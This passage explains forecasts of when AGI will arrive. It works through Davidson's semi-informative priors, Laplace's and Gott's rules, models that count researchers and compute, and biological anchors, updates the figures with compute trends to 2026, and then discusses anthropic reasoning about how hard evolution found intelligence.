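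The estimated annual chance of AGI falls with each failure, but that does not mean AGI gets harder to build. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, separates the true chance p, which the model holds fixed, from the forecaster's belief about p. Each failure makes low values of p more credible, which lowers the forecaster's average estimate of p.

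### The forecast at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years. With one virtual success and a start date of 1956, the formula gives these results:

| First-trial probability | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 22% |

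These figures assume that AGI, in Davidson's demanding sense, does not yet exist. They also leave out everything AI systems can do.

The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4.2% at the start of 2021 and is 2.6% now. With the end year fixed, the years without AGI so far and the years remaining always total 80, so the denominator stays at 379. Each further year without AGI lowers the numerator by one and the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. An estimate that always covers the next ten years falls much more slowly.

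### How much each input matters

The first-trial probability affects the forecast most and is the hardest input to estimate. Halving it roughly halves the forecast when it is very low, but when it is high, the forecast depends mainly on the number of failures. With one virtual success and 70 failures, the ten-year probability stays below 10/80, or 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability is.

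The number of virtual successes should reflect how much the forecaster knows about AGI's difficulty. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed the report, helped Davidson connect this to the choice of comparison projects. If AGI clearly belonged with one set of projects that had all taken about the same time, a forecaster could be confident and use many virtual successes. But the available sets differ from each other and vary a lot internally, which is a reason to use few.

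Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of research then fails. With a tenth of a virtual success, the annual chance drops to 1/1,100. With ten virtual successes, it drops only to 1/110. Davidson thinks the first drop is too large, because the first 50 years of failure would already cut the chance to 1/600, and 50 failures are not that surprising for someone who started at 1/100. He thinks the second drop is too small, because a century of failure is somewhat surprising: if the true chance were 1/100 a year, it would happen about 37% of the time. He prefers values between a half, which lowers the chance to 1/300, and one, which lowers it to 1/200. At the end of 2026, using a half instead of one lowers the central ten-year forecast from 2.6% to 2.2%.

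Even this exaggerates the difference. To keep an even chance of AGI within the first century, a forecaster needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success, but closer to 1/50 with half a virtual success. When Davidson makes that adjustment, his estimates for 2036 are 8.9% and 8.0% respectively.

The start date matters mainly when the first-trial probability is high, because years without success then lower the forecast more. Davidson considers starting in about 2000, when, by one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain uses. That leaves 26 years without success instead of 70. The ten-year forecast rises from 5.6% to 7.4% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% if it is 1/300.

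The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year since then as a full trial makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. Weighting the early years by how much progress they contained reduces them to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years. Adding those to the 70 failures lowers the central ten-year forecast only to between 1.7% and 1.9%.

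Changing the trial from a year to a month barely changes the probability. Defining trials by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power changes it more, because both have grown unusually fast.

### Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible

All of these calculations assume that AGI will arrive eventually if research continues for long enough. A forecaster may want to set aside some probability that it never will, and Davidson's central estimate starts with 10%. This is fairly small because most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and human beings show that general intelligence can exist.

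The 10% weight on impossibility grows as failures accumulate. Seventy years of failure were certain if AGI is impossible, but had a probability of 299/369, or 81%, if AGI is possible and the first-trial probability was 1/300. Bayes' rule raises the weight on impossibility from 10% to 12%, which lowers the ten-year forecast from 2.6% to 2.3%. With a starting weight of 20%, the forecast would be 2.0%.

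The effect is much larger for someone who began with great optimism. In Davidson's calculations, if the first-trial probability is 1/10, the lack of success up to 2020 raises an initial 20% weight on impossibility to 67%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, compared with 7.7% for a first-trial probability of 1/20. Past a certain point, a more optimistic start lowers the forecast, because AGI should have arrived long ago if it were possible. Davidson regards updates this large as implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

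### Updating the weights on rival starting points

The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range. The chance of 70 failures is 59% if the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 93% if it is 1/1,000, so the weights shift from 50:50 to about 39:61. The combined forecast is 2.7% for ten years and 5.2% for twenty. Davidson's central value of 1/300 gives a very close result, so a forecaster who can't decide between the two ends can use it instead.

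Davidson says he changed his mind about whether updating the weights is optional after working through examples like the following. A button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and Alex thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If he never changes those weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so he must give a 58% chance to at least one sound in three presses. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button cannot make a sound. These beliefs contradict each other, and someone could offer Alex a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose money on. He avoids this by becoming more confident, after each silent press, that the button never makes a sound.

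### What past failure can show

Davidson finds that the long history of failed attempts to build AGI counts against confident forecasts of early arrival, but cannot by itself justify the common claim that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon.

His most sceptical first-trial probability, 1/1,000, gives a 1.5% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Without the 64 failures, the same calculation gives 1.6%. The low figure comes almost entirely from the belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. Anyone who held that belief expected 64 years of failure, so they should barely have changed their mind by 2020. Starting with Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the failures lower the estimate a great deal, but it is still 20% for the same period.

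Seventy years of failure therefore cannot justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1%. Sceptics who give that estimate need some other argument, such as evidence that AGI was always going to be exceptionally hard or that existing systems are much further from it than they look.

This conclusion depends on the number of virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, was 8.9% for one virtual success but only 2.0% for a tenth of one. Using a tenth would suit someone who had believed in 1956 that AGI would be either very easy or almost impossible. Failure would quickly rule out "very easy", so that person could fairly cite the record as a reason for a low forecast. Davidson replies that nobody starting from his limited evidence had grounds for such a divided view.

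### Rules that use only the time elapsed

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think that his visit came at a special point in the wall's life, so he gave a 50% chance that it came during the middle half. If he was there at the start of that half, a quarter of the wall's life had passed and three times its current age remained. If he was there at the end, only a third of its current age remained. He could therefore be 50% confident that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years after his visit.

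Gott published the argument in 1993 and named it after Copernicus, who had argued that the Earth is not at the center of the universe. If something has lasted n years, the argument gives it an m/(n + m) chance of ending within the next m years. The wait for AGI has lasted 70 years, so the argument gives it a 12.5% chance of ending within ten years and a 22% chance within twenty, almost exactly the same as Laplace's rule.

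It also has the same weakness, since it would give Davidson's month-old office block an even chance of coming down within another month. Gott's reasoning works best when we know nothing else about the subject, or when something has lasted so much longer than expected that earlier expectations no longer matter.

Gott's calculation also depends on what counts as a random moment. It treats every year of the wait as equally likely to be the one in which we ask, but far more people ask about AGI now than in 1960. If we are instead equally likely to be any of the people who ask, and their number doubles at a steady rate until AGI arrives, about half of them will ask within one doubling time of its arrival. The same assumption that we are not special would then imply a much shorter wait.

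Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a more flexible rule in 2013. They used a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail that economists often use for incomes. If the wait has lasted n years, the chance that it ends within the next m is

1 − (n/(n + m))^a

Setting a to 1 gives Gott's formula. Setting it to one half gives 6.5% for the next ten years and 12% for the next twenty. Fallenstein and Mennen meant their method for predicting when clear signs of AGI's approach would appear, which makes sense if those signs would come well before AGI. Because the distribution has a long tail, centuries of failure would not make a forecaster more and more confident that AGI will arrive in the next year, as a bell curve would.

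Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the future period to the past period of failure. The chance of success in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure therefore equals the chance in the next 30 after 30. Davidson accepts this late in a long search but not near the beginning, because it would mean that AGI was as likely to arrive in the second year after one year of failure as in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure.

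His own model turns into a Pareto distribution, with a equal to the number of virtual successes, once n/v is much larger than N and past failures have become the main reason for doubt. With N = 300 and 70 failures, the model is far from that point, which is why it gives 2.6% for the next decade while Gott's formula gives 12.5%. The choice between them depends on whether the difficulty of other ambitious projects is still informative about AGI after 70 years, which it is if such projects typically take centuries.

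Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil came to the subject from the problem of dividing time into trials. Their time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, published in 2022, replaces the trials with a continuous record. If an event has happened S times in T years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next t years is

1 − (1 + t/T)^(−S)

The formula depends only on the ratio of t to T, so it gives the same result whether time is measured in months or years. It is useful for events that have already happened several times, such as wars or market crashes. AGI has never happened, and with S = 0 the formula gives it a chance of zero. The forecaster has to add a virtual success, and with exactly one the formula becomes Gott's again. It still doesn't account for how hard AGI is to build.

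### Whether research is a series of trials

Each year's research builds on the last, so the years are not separate attempts with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957. A realistic annual chance would have started near zero and risen as the field developed, but in Davidson's model the chance is highest in the first year and falls from then on.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is false. One remedy he offers is to start the count later, when success had become possible. He also tested models that require several breakthroughs, in which the chance of success starts low and then climbs. After a few decades of research, the annual chances in these models were within a factor of two of his original ones.

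His more general defence is that the method does not need trials. The formulas describe a curve that spreads probability over the total time AGI might take, and a forecaster could adopt that curve directly. Choosing a different curve changes the answer only modestly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's curve gives 4.2% for 2021 to 2036, compared with 5.2% for a curve on which failure does not lower the chance of later success and 5.3% for one that spreads probability evenly over the years. He expects any reasonable alternative to give an answer within a factor of two of his, provided it starts from the same view of how hard AGI is and does not treat the next few years as special.

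That condition excludes some reasonable views, such as that AGI will almost certainly arrive within a century of the start date but probably not within the first few decades. In Davidson's model with one virtual success, a 90% chance of AGI within 100 years requires a 50% chance within the first eleven. He recommends a different distribution for anyone who is confident that AGI will arrive by a particular date.

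The economist Robin Hanson raised a related problem in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020). He feared that the model left out too many important details. If the true distribution is concentrated around some future date, while the model's curve falls steadily from the start, the two may have similar medians but give very different probabilities for the early years. Hanson was therefore more willing to trust the model for medians than for low percentiles, which Davidson had set out to estimate.

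With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the curve puts 19% of its probability before the end of 2026 and 21% before the end of 2036. The forecast for the next decade comes from the small probability between those dates, which fall long before the curve's median of 299 years. A modest change in the curve's shape could double or halve that probability. Davidson's factor of two describes this risk fairly, but it means the 2.6% forecast could easily be 1.3% or 5%.

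### Whether "first trial" means anything

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* accepted the series of trials as a reasonable simplification but rejected the first-trial probability. The commenter argued that no clear-cut event counts as the first trial, that its probability has no sensible value, and that knowing it would not help estimate the probability of later trials anyway. On this view, the model is useless rather than "semi-informative".

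The mathematics resolves part of this. With one virtual success, a forecaster who started at 1/10 and then saw ten failures gives the next trial the same chance as one who starts at 1/20 with no failures, and both will update in the same way afterwards. Likewise, starting at 1/300 in 1956 and counting 70 failures is equivalent to starting at 1/370 today. The model therefore does not need a historic first attempt, and a forecaster who dislikes the phrase can choose a median waiting time instead.

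The doubt about whether the number has a sensible value is harder to dismiss. The number, whether expressed as a first-trial probability or a median wait, comes from the comparison cases and from judgement about how far AGI resembles them. The formula keeps the probabilities we derive from that judgement consistent with each other, but it cannot improve the judgement itself.

### Whether one number is enough

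Hájek and Strasser reviewed a draft of Davidson's report that put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7.3%. They objected that the decimal place hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices behind the inputs. They recommended a wider range and raised the possibility that, with evidence this poor, no single probability is justified. Davidson rounded the estimate to 8% in the published report, and he says only the first significant figure of his results is meaningful.

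The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thought Davidson's estimate was as reasonable as any other single figure, but he doubted that a single figure was the right goal. A person might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to one whose bias they know nothing about. The two cases call for different degrees of caution, but the 50% figure does not distinguish them. Halpern also thought the model made too little allowance for events nobody had listed, such as a government turning against AI research, or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first.

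He would keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and choose the action that limits regret. In his reply, Davidson illustrated how this differs from averaging the distributions. Suppose investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and not investing is worth 1 in either case. Four out of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near. Averaging them gives investment an expected value of 0.6, which is less than 1, so a person who maximises expected value does not invest. But a person who invests can lose at most 1 by being wrong, while a person who doesn't can lose 2. Someone who wants to limit the worst regret therefore invests, even with the same five distributions.

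## Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

The calendar-year model gives 1957 and 2019 the same weight, but perhaps ten people worked on AI in 1956, and by one count 22,400 published research on it in 2019. Davidson therefore ran his model again, measuring trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both have grown unusually fast. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' work and about 15% using computing power.

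### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Davidson rejects the obvious unit, the researcher-year (one year of work by one person), because a thousand years of failure would leave the forecaster as optimistic about the next year as before. This happens because the field is growing so fast. If the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11% a year, it doubles about every seven years, so the next seven years will contain as many trials as the field's whole history. After enough failures, the forecast settles at an even chance of AGI in every seven-year period.

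He counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. A trial therefore takes one researcher-year when a field has done 100 researcher-years of work, and 1,000 when it has done 100,000.

The justification comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly improvement in technology = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present research. Past discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above zero, and make further progress harder if it is below zero, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a fairly steady percentage rate. That implies φ is less than 1, since otherwise the extra researchers would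 have raised that rate.

When φ is less than 1, the level of technology is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is all the research done so far. If φ is one half, a 1% increase in R raises the level of technology by about 2%, whether R is a hundred researcher-years or a hundred million.

Davidson then explicitly assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Giving equal chances to equal absolute improvements instead would concentrate the probability in a narrow range of research effort, and Davidson doesn't think anyone knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take.

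The choice of 1% is arbitrary, and the steps can be as small as we like. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI during the next stretch of growth becomes

P = m/(B + n + m)

This formula replaces the years in the calendar-year formula with the logarithm of growth in the input. On that scale, B is the growth that, judged at the outset, would have given an even chance of AGI, n is the growth so far, and m is the growth to come.

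### Researchers

To find B, Davidson uses the growth rate of an ordinary research field. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. His central first-trial probability of 1/300 implied a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years. Growth of 4.3% a year over that period is a 290,000-fold increase, which has a natural logarithm of 12.6.

AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson uses 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. The 64 years to 2020 then contain 6.7 units of growth and the 16 years to 2036 contain 1.7:

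1.7/(12.6 + 6.7 + 1.7) = 8%

Each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The forecast rises by less than that factor, because the past years without success also count for two and a half times as much.

The result depends moderately on the growth rates. The estimates for AI in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, which would give probabilities of 3.2% and 11%. If ordinary fields grow at 8.6% a year, the high end for individual fields in his data, the probability drops from 8% to 5.1%.

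### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train an AI system. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the training compute of the largest run to date. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but that was harder to measure and forecast.

He finds B by comparing computation with research. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. One doubling of research is therefore equivalent to about five doublings of computation, and B becomes five times 12.6, or 27.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

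The count starts from the computation that $1 would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the cost of the largest run had risen to $4.6 million, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Together that makes 17.7 orders of magnitude of growth. Davidson expected the price to fall by two more by 2036. If spending on the largest run reached $100 million, total growth from 2020 would be 3.3:

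3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 7%

If spending reached $100 billion, computing power would grow by 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI would be about 13% in Davidson's table. The rounded inputs used here give 12%.

The exchange rate between research and compute is the weakest input, since it comes from one image-recognition test. If one doubling of research were equivalent to only one doubling of compute, the two forecasts would be 13% and 22%. If it were equivalent to ten, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%. With an exchange rate of one and spending that reaches $100 billion, even someone extremely sceptical, with a first-trial probability of 1/3,000, gets 8.1% from compute, compared with 0.5% from calendar years.

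### The combined estimate

Davidson's overall figure of 8% is a weighted average of these versions, after he adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. His low and high estimates combine several cautious or several aggressive choices:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
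| Starting weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Spending on the largest run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The high estimate also puts 80% of its weight on late start dates, which remove most of the effect of past failure. A late start matters more here than it did for calendar years, because a fast-growing input means more failed trials in the same period. Starting in 2000 would raise the high estimate for researchers alone from 15% to 25%.

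Davidson set the weights by intuition. The calendar-year model, the researcher model and one form of the compute model all depend on the same guess of 1/300, so averaging the models won't correct an error in that guess.

### A model with an end-point

None of these versions works for a forecaster who thinks some amount of computation would almost certainly be enough. Even if that amount is very large, fitting Davidson's curve to this belief would put most of the probability near the start, as it would with a distant deadline in years.

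For this case Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between two limits (a log-uniform distribution). His lower limit is about 10^21 FLOP. It assumes that developers would have to run the first AGI for at least two weeks to fix its faults, and it uses his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that matching the human brain would take about 10^15 FLOP per second. The upper limit is 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson reserves 20% for the possibility that even this is not enough. The other 80% covers 20 orders of magnitude, so each gets 4%.

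GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so by 2020 developers had covered 2.5 orders of magnitude without reaching AGI, which left 90% of the original probability. On the $100 million assumption, the next 3.3 orders of magnitude hold 13.4% of the original probability. Dividing that by 0.90 gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. On the $100 billion assumption, Davidson gets 29%.

In this model, each failure raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed, whereas in Laplace's it lowers that chance. If a key has an 80% chance of being in one of 20 equally likely drawers and a 20% chance of being somewhere else, the first drawer has a 4% chance of holding it. If the first ten are empty, 60% of the original probability remains, so the next drawer's chance rises to 4/60, or 6.7%. After 19 empty drawers, the last drawer's chance is 4/24, or 17%.

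In a Laplace-type model whose median is also 20 orders of magnitude above the start, the first order of magnitude has a 1/21 chance of producing AGI, or 4.8%. After ten failures, the chance for the next one falls to 1/31, or 3.2%, and after nineteen it falls to 2.5%. The chance falls because the model sets no upper limit on how many orders of magnitude AGI might take, and each failure suggests that it will take more than we thought.

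The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the upper limit is credible. If evolution's computation really would be enough, each order of magnitude that developers try without success brings them closer to an amount that works, so the probability of success at the next one should rise. There is no basis for that rise if the limit is just a very large number.

### Biological anchors

The upper limit comes from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known forecast of this kind. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of that year. She based this estimate on several "biological anchors", including the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, the size of neural networks comparable to the brain, the information in the human genome, and evolution. She weighted these, lowered the requirement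 each year to account for better algorithms, and estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her median was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

Later reviews found that Cotra's largest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but had little evidence beyond the ImageNet study. Later estimates for language models found that the computation needed fell about threefold a year. Over six years, her assumption implies roughly a fivefold reduction, while the later estimates imply about 700-fold. Most of her other inputs held up much better.

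Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021, arguing that brains and computer programs work so differently that knowing how much computation a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much a program needs. The objection is strongest against the narrower anchors. Davidson's version of the childhood anchor, for example, gives an even chance of AGI by 10^24 FLOP, which developers passed long ago. The objection applies less to the log-uniform model, which uses biology only to set limits 20 orders of magnitude apart, but the model still assumes that those limits are informative about how much computation a program needs.

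### How much of the expected growth has happened

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 1,700 times GPT-3's total, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more.

Davidson's $100 million scenario projected 3.3 orders of magnitude of growth between 2020 and 2036, and about 96% of that has already happened. The figure is 74% for his $1 billion scenario and 50% for his $100 billion scenario. Spending has also grown faster than expected. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

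The true record is probably higher, because developers often keep their figures secret. If the fivefold trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and almost all the growth in the $1 billion scenario would have happened by then.

The largest training run has also become a less reliable measure of effort. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and applied it to a smaller model. GPT-5 therefore adds no trial in Davidson's compute model. A broader measure would include experiments and unreleased models, and Epoch AI has begun comparing companies' total spending on research computing with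 the cost of their final training runs.

Davidson's estimate of growth in the number of researchers is harder to update. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still tracks publications and conference attendance, the kinds of data he used. But companies keep much of their research private, and a count of people leaves out research done by AI systems. The calculations below use his growth rate of 11%, and also a rate of 21%.

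### How long the growth can last

Fivefold annual growth cannot continue for another decade. It would multiply the computation used in the largest training run by almost ten million. Suppose that run costs $300 million today and the price of computation keeps falling at the rate Davidson assumed, a factor of ten every eight years. The largest run would then cost about $60 billion at the end of 2030, an enormous sum but one the largest companies could afford. At the end of 2036 it would cost about $165 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year.

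The supply of chips suggests a similar date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. They can therefore grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a developer that started with 10% of the total and grew fivefold a year would need all the world's AI computing power in about three and a half years. It could delay this limit by using more of its own chips for a single run. After that, its growth would depend on how many chips the world makes.

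Training runs have also become longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects this trend could end around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would become about threefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Electricity is another constraint. Stanford HAI reports that AI data centres can already draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand.

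Growth could slow later than 2030 if chips improve faster than expected, or if AI raises economic output enough for companies to afford much larger training runs. It could slow sooner if investors lose confidence. But growth at anything like the recent pace through the 2030s would require an economy very different from today's, perhaps one that AI had already transformed.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

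The table below shows the results of rerunning each model with Grok 4's training run as the largest so far. The low end of each compute range assumes spending on the largest run stays constant and only the price of computation falls. The high end assumes fivefold growth until the end of 2030 and falling prices alone after that. The evolution-based row uses Davidson's formula, starting at 10^21 FLOP, with a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP.

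| Model | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Within 10 years, as of 2026 | Within 20 years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Researchers, growing 11% a year | 8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Compute, converted from research | 7–13% | 2.5–6.9% | 4.9–9.0% |
| Compute, evolution-based median | 13–22% | 4.6–12% | 8.9–16% |
| Compute, log-uniform | 15–29% | 6.5–18% | 13–25% |
| Davidson's central weights | 8% | 3.2–5.0% | 6.2–7.8% |

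If research grows by 21% a year from now on, the researcher model gives 8.7% for ten years and 16% for twenty.

The combined forecast for 2036 has fallen from 8% to between 3% and 5%, because six of the 16 years have passed and developers have used up much of the expected growth in compute without reaching AGI. Davidson had calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

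The log-uniform model gives the highest forecasts. In its fast-growth case, more than half of the 25% chance of AGI in the next twenty years falls before the end of 2030, because compute grows by 2.8 orders of magnitude in the four years of fast growth and by only two in the sixteen years after them. If growth does slow and AGI has not arrived by then, the chance per year will drop sharply, even though the chance per order of magnitude keeps rising.

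With constant spending, an undisclosed training run ten times larger than Grok 4's would raise the log-uniform forecast for ten years only from 6.5% to 6.8% and leave the converted compute forecast at 2.5%.

Better algorithms could make far more difference. The log-uniform model counts only raw computation, but if its limits describe what AGI would take with 2020 methods, an algorithm that needs a third as much computation has the same effect as tripling the size of a training run. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020 and continue to do so, the model's ten-year forecast rises to roughly 35–50%. This is no longer a starting probability, because the threefold estimate comes from studying how existing AI systems improved. The forecast may also be too high, because algorithms could improve more slowly if the compute available for researchers' experiments grows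 more slowly.

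## What the evolution of humans says about how hard AGI is

The log-uniform model gave an 80% chance that the amount of computation evolution used would be enough for AGI. An older argument supports such confidence. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1970s and compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers concluded from a similar argument that we can probably build human-level AI "before long".

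*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, engineers repeat evolution's search on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward simulation would need more computing power than another century of progress at the usual rate would provide. Programmers could make the search far more efficient, but nobody knew by how much.

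In the other version, evolution is evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind search found intelligence, workable designs cannot be very rare, so engineers should be able to find one too. This argument assumes that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, and that engineers can solve problems that were not hard for evolution. Support for the second assumption has to come from other evidence, such as the record of AI research. Shulman and Bostrom mostly examine the first.

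### Why our existence may prove little

Whether most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10^1000 does, everyone who asks how intelligence arose lives on a planet where it did. Similarly, if reporters interview only lottery winners, everyone they interview has won, whatever the odds were.

This is an observation selection effect. We could not have observed the opposite, because planets without intelligence have no observers. How much we can still infer from our existence depends on which rule we use to reason from it, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

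Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room and knows how the setup works. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here is everyone God created.
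- **The self-indication assumption** adds that, since you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

| Rule | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Heads and tails equally probable | Heads 100 times as probable |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | Tails 100 times as probable | Heads and tails equally probable |

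A low room number was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100 for heads. Self-indication multiplies the odds of tails by 100, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, so the two factors cancel.

Under self-sampling, with intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because all such beings live where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Under self-indication, it is overwhelming evidence, because easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Our existence therefore makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as probable relative to hard evolution. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts self-indication should still risk ten billion dollars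 to win a cent by betting that hard evolution is false.

Self-indication favours a middling difficulty, at which intelligence takes billions of years to evolve but does so fairly reliably. It favours this over easier evolution because, if intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have settled Earth first.

Few people are comfortable with self-indication, because it requires anyone who gives any probability at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it without any astronomical evidence. Self-sampling has a different weakness, which is that its results depend on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who have found themselves in rooms 1 to 10, learning the room number doesn't change the probabilities.

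*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a third method. It multiplies the chance that a person with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person from all observers. A universe with more observers raises the first chance and lowers the second by the same factor, so the number of observers cancels. Our existence then shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer. If there are a million suitable planets, our existence is evidence against the chance of observers evolving on each planet being well below one in a million, but it doesn't help us distinguish a chance of one in ten thousand from one in ten.

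The self-indication assumption would settle the first premise in favour of the evolutionary argument. But the assumption is disputed, and a forecaster who does not want to rely on it so heavily needs evidence of a kind that selection effects could not have guaranteed we would see.

### Intelligence outside the human line

Selection effects guarantee that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors. They do not guarantee that similar abilities evolved in other lineages, so they cannot explain the cases where that happened.

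The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive rivals to protect their food. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the non-human great apes in intelligence.

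So complex learning, memory and tool use were probably not extraordinary accidents, given the earliest nervous systems and conditions on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons not to go much further:

- All these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once. They may also share some less visible advantage, just as the very different eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use the same family of proteins.
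- Their brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but programmers cannot easily adapt them to anything else.
- No other living species has reached the human level, so the last part of the journey could still be hard. Humans may have prevented others from completing it, however, by driving competitors extinct and taking over their niche.

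Some older fossil data suggest that brain size relative to body size stagnated while dinosaurs dominated and rose only after they died out. If that is right, crows, elephants and humans all became intelligent partly because of the same asteroid impact. Octopuses are better evidence because they lived in the sea and their line separated from ours much earlier.

### Carter's hard steps

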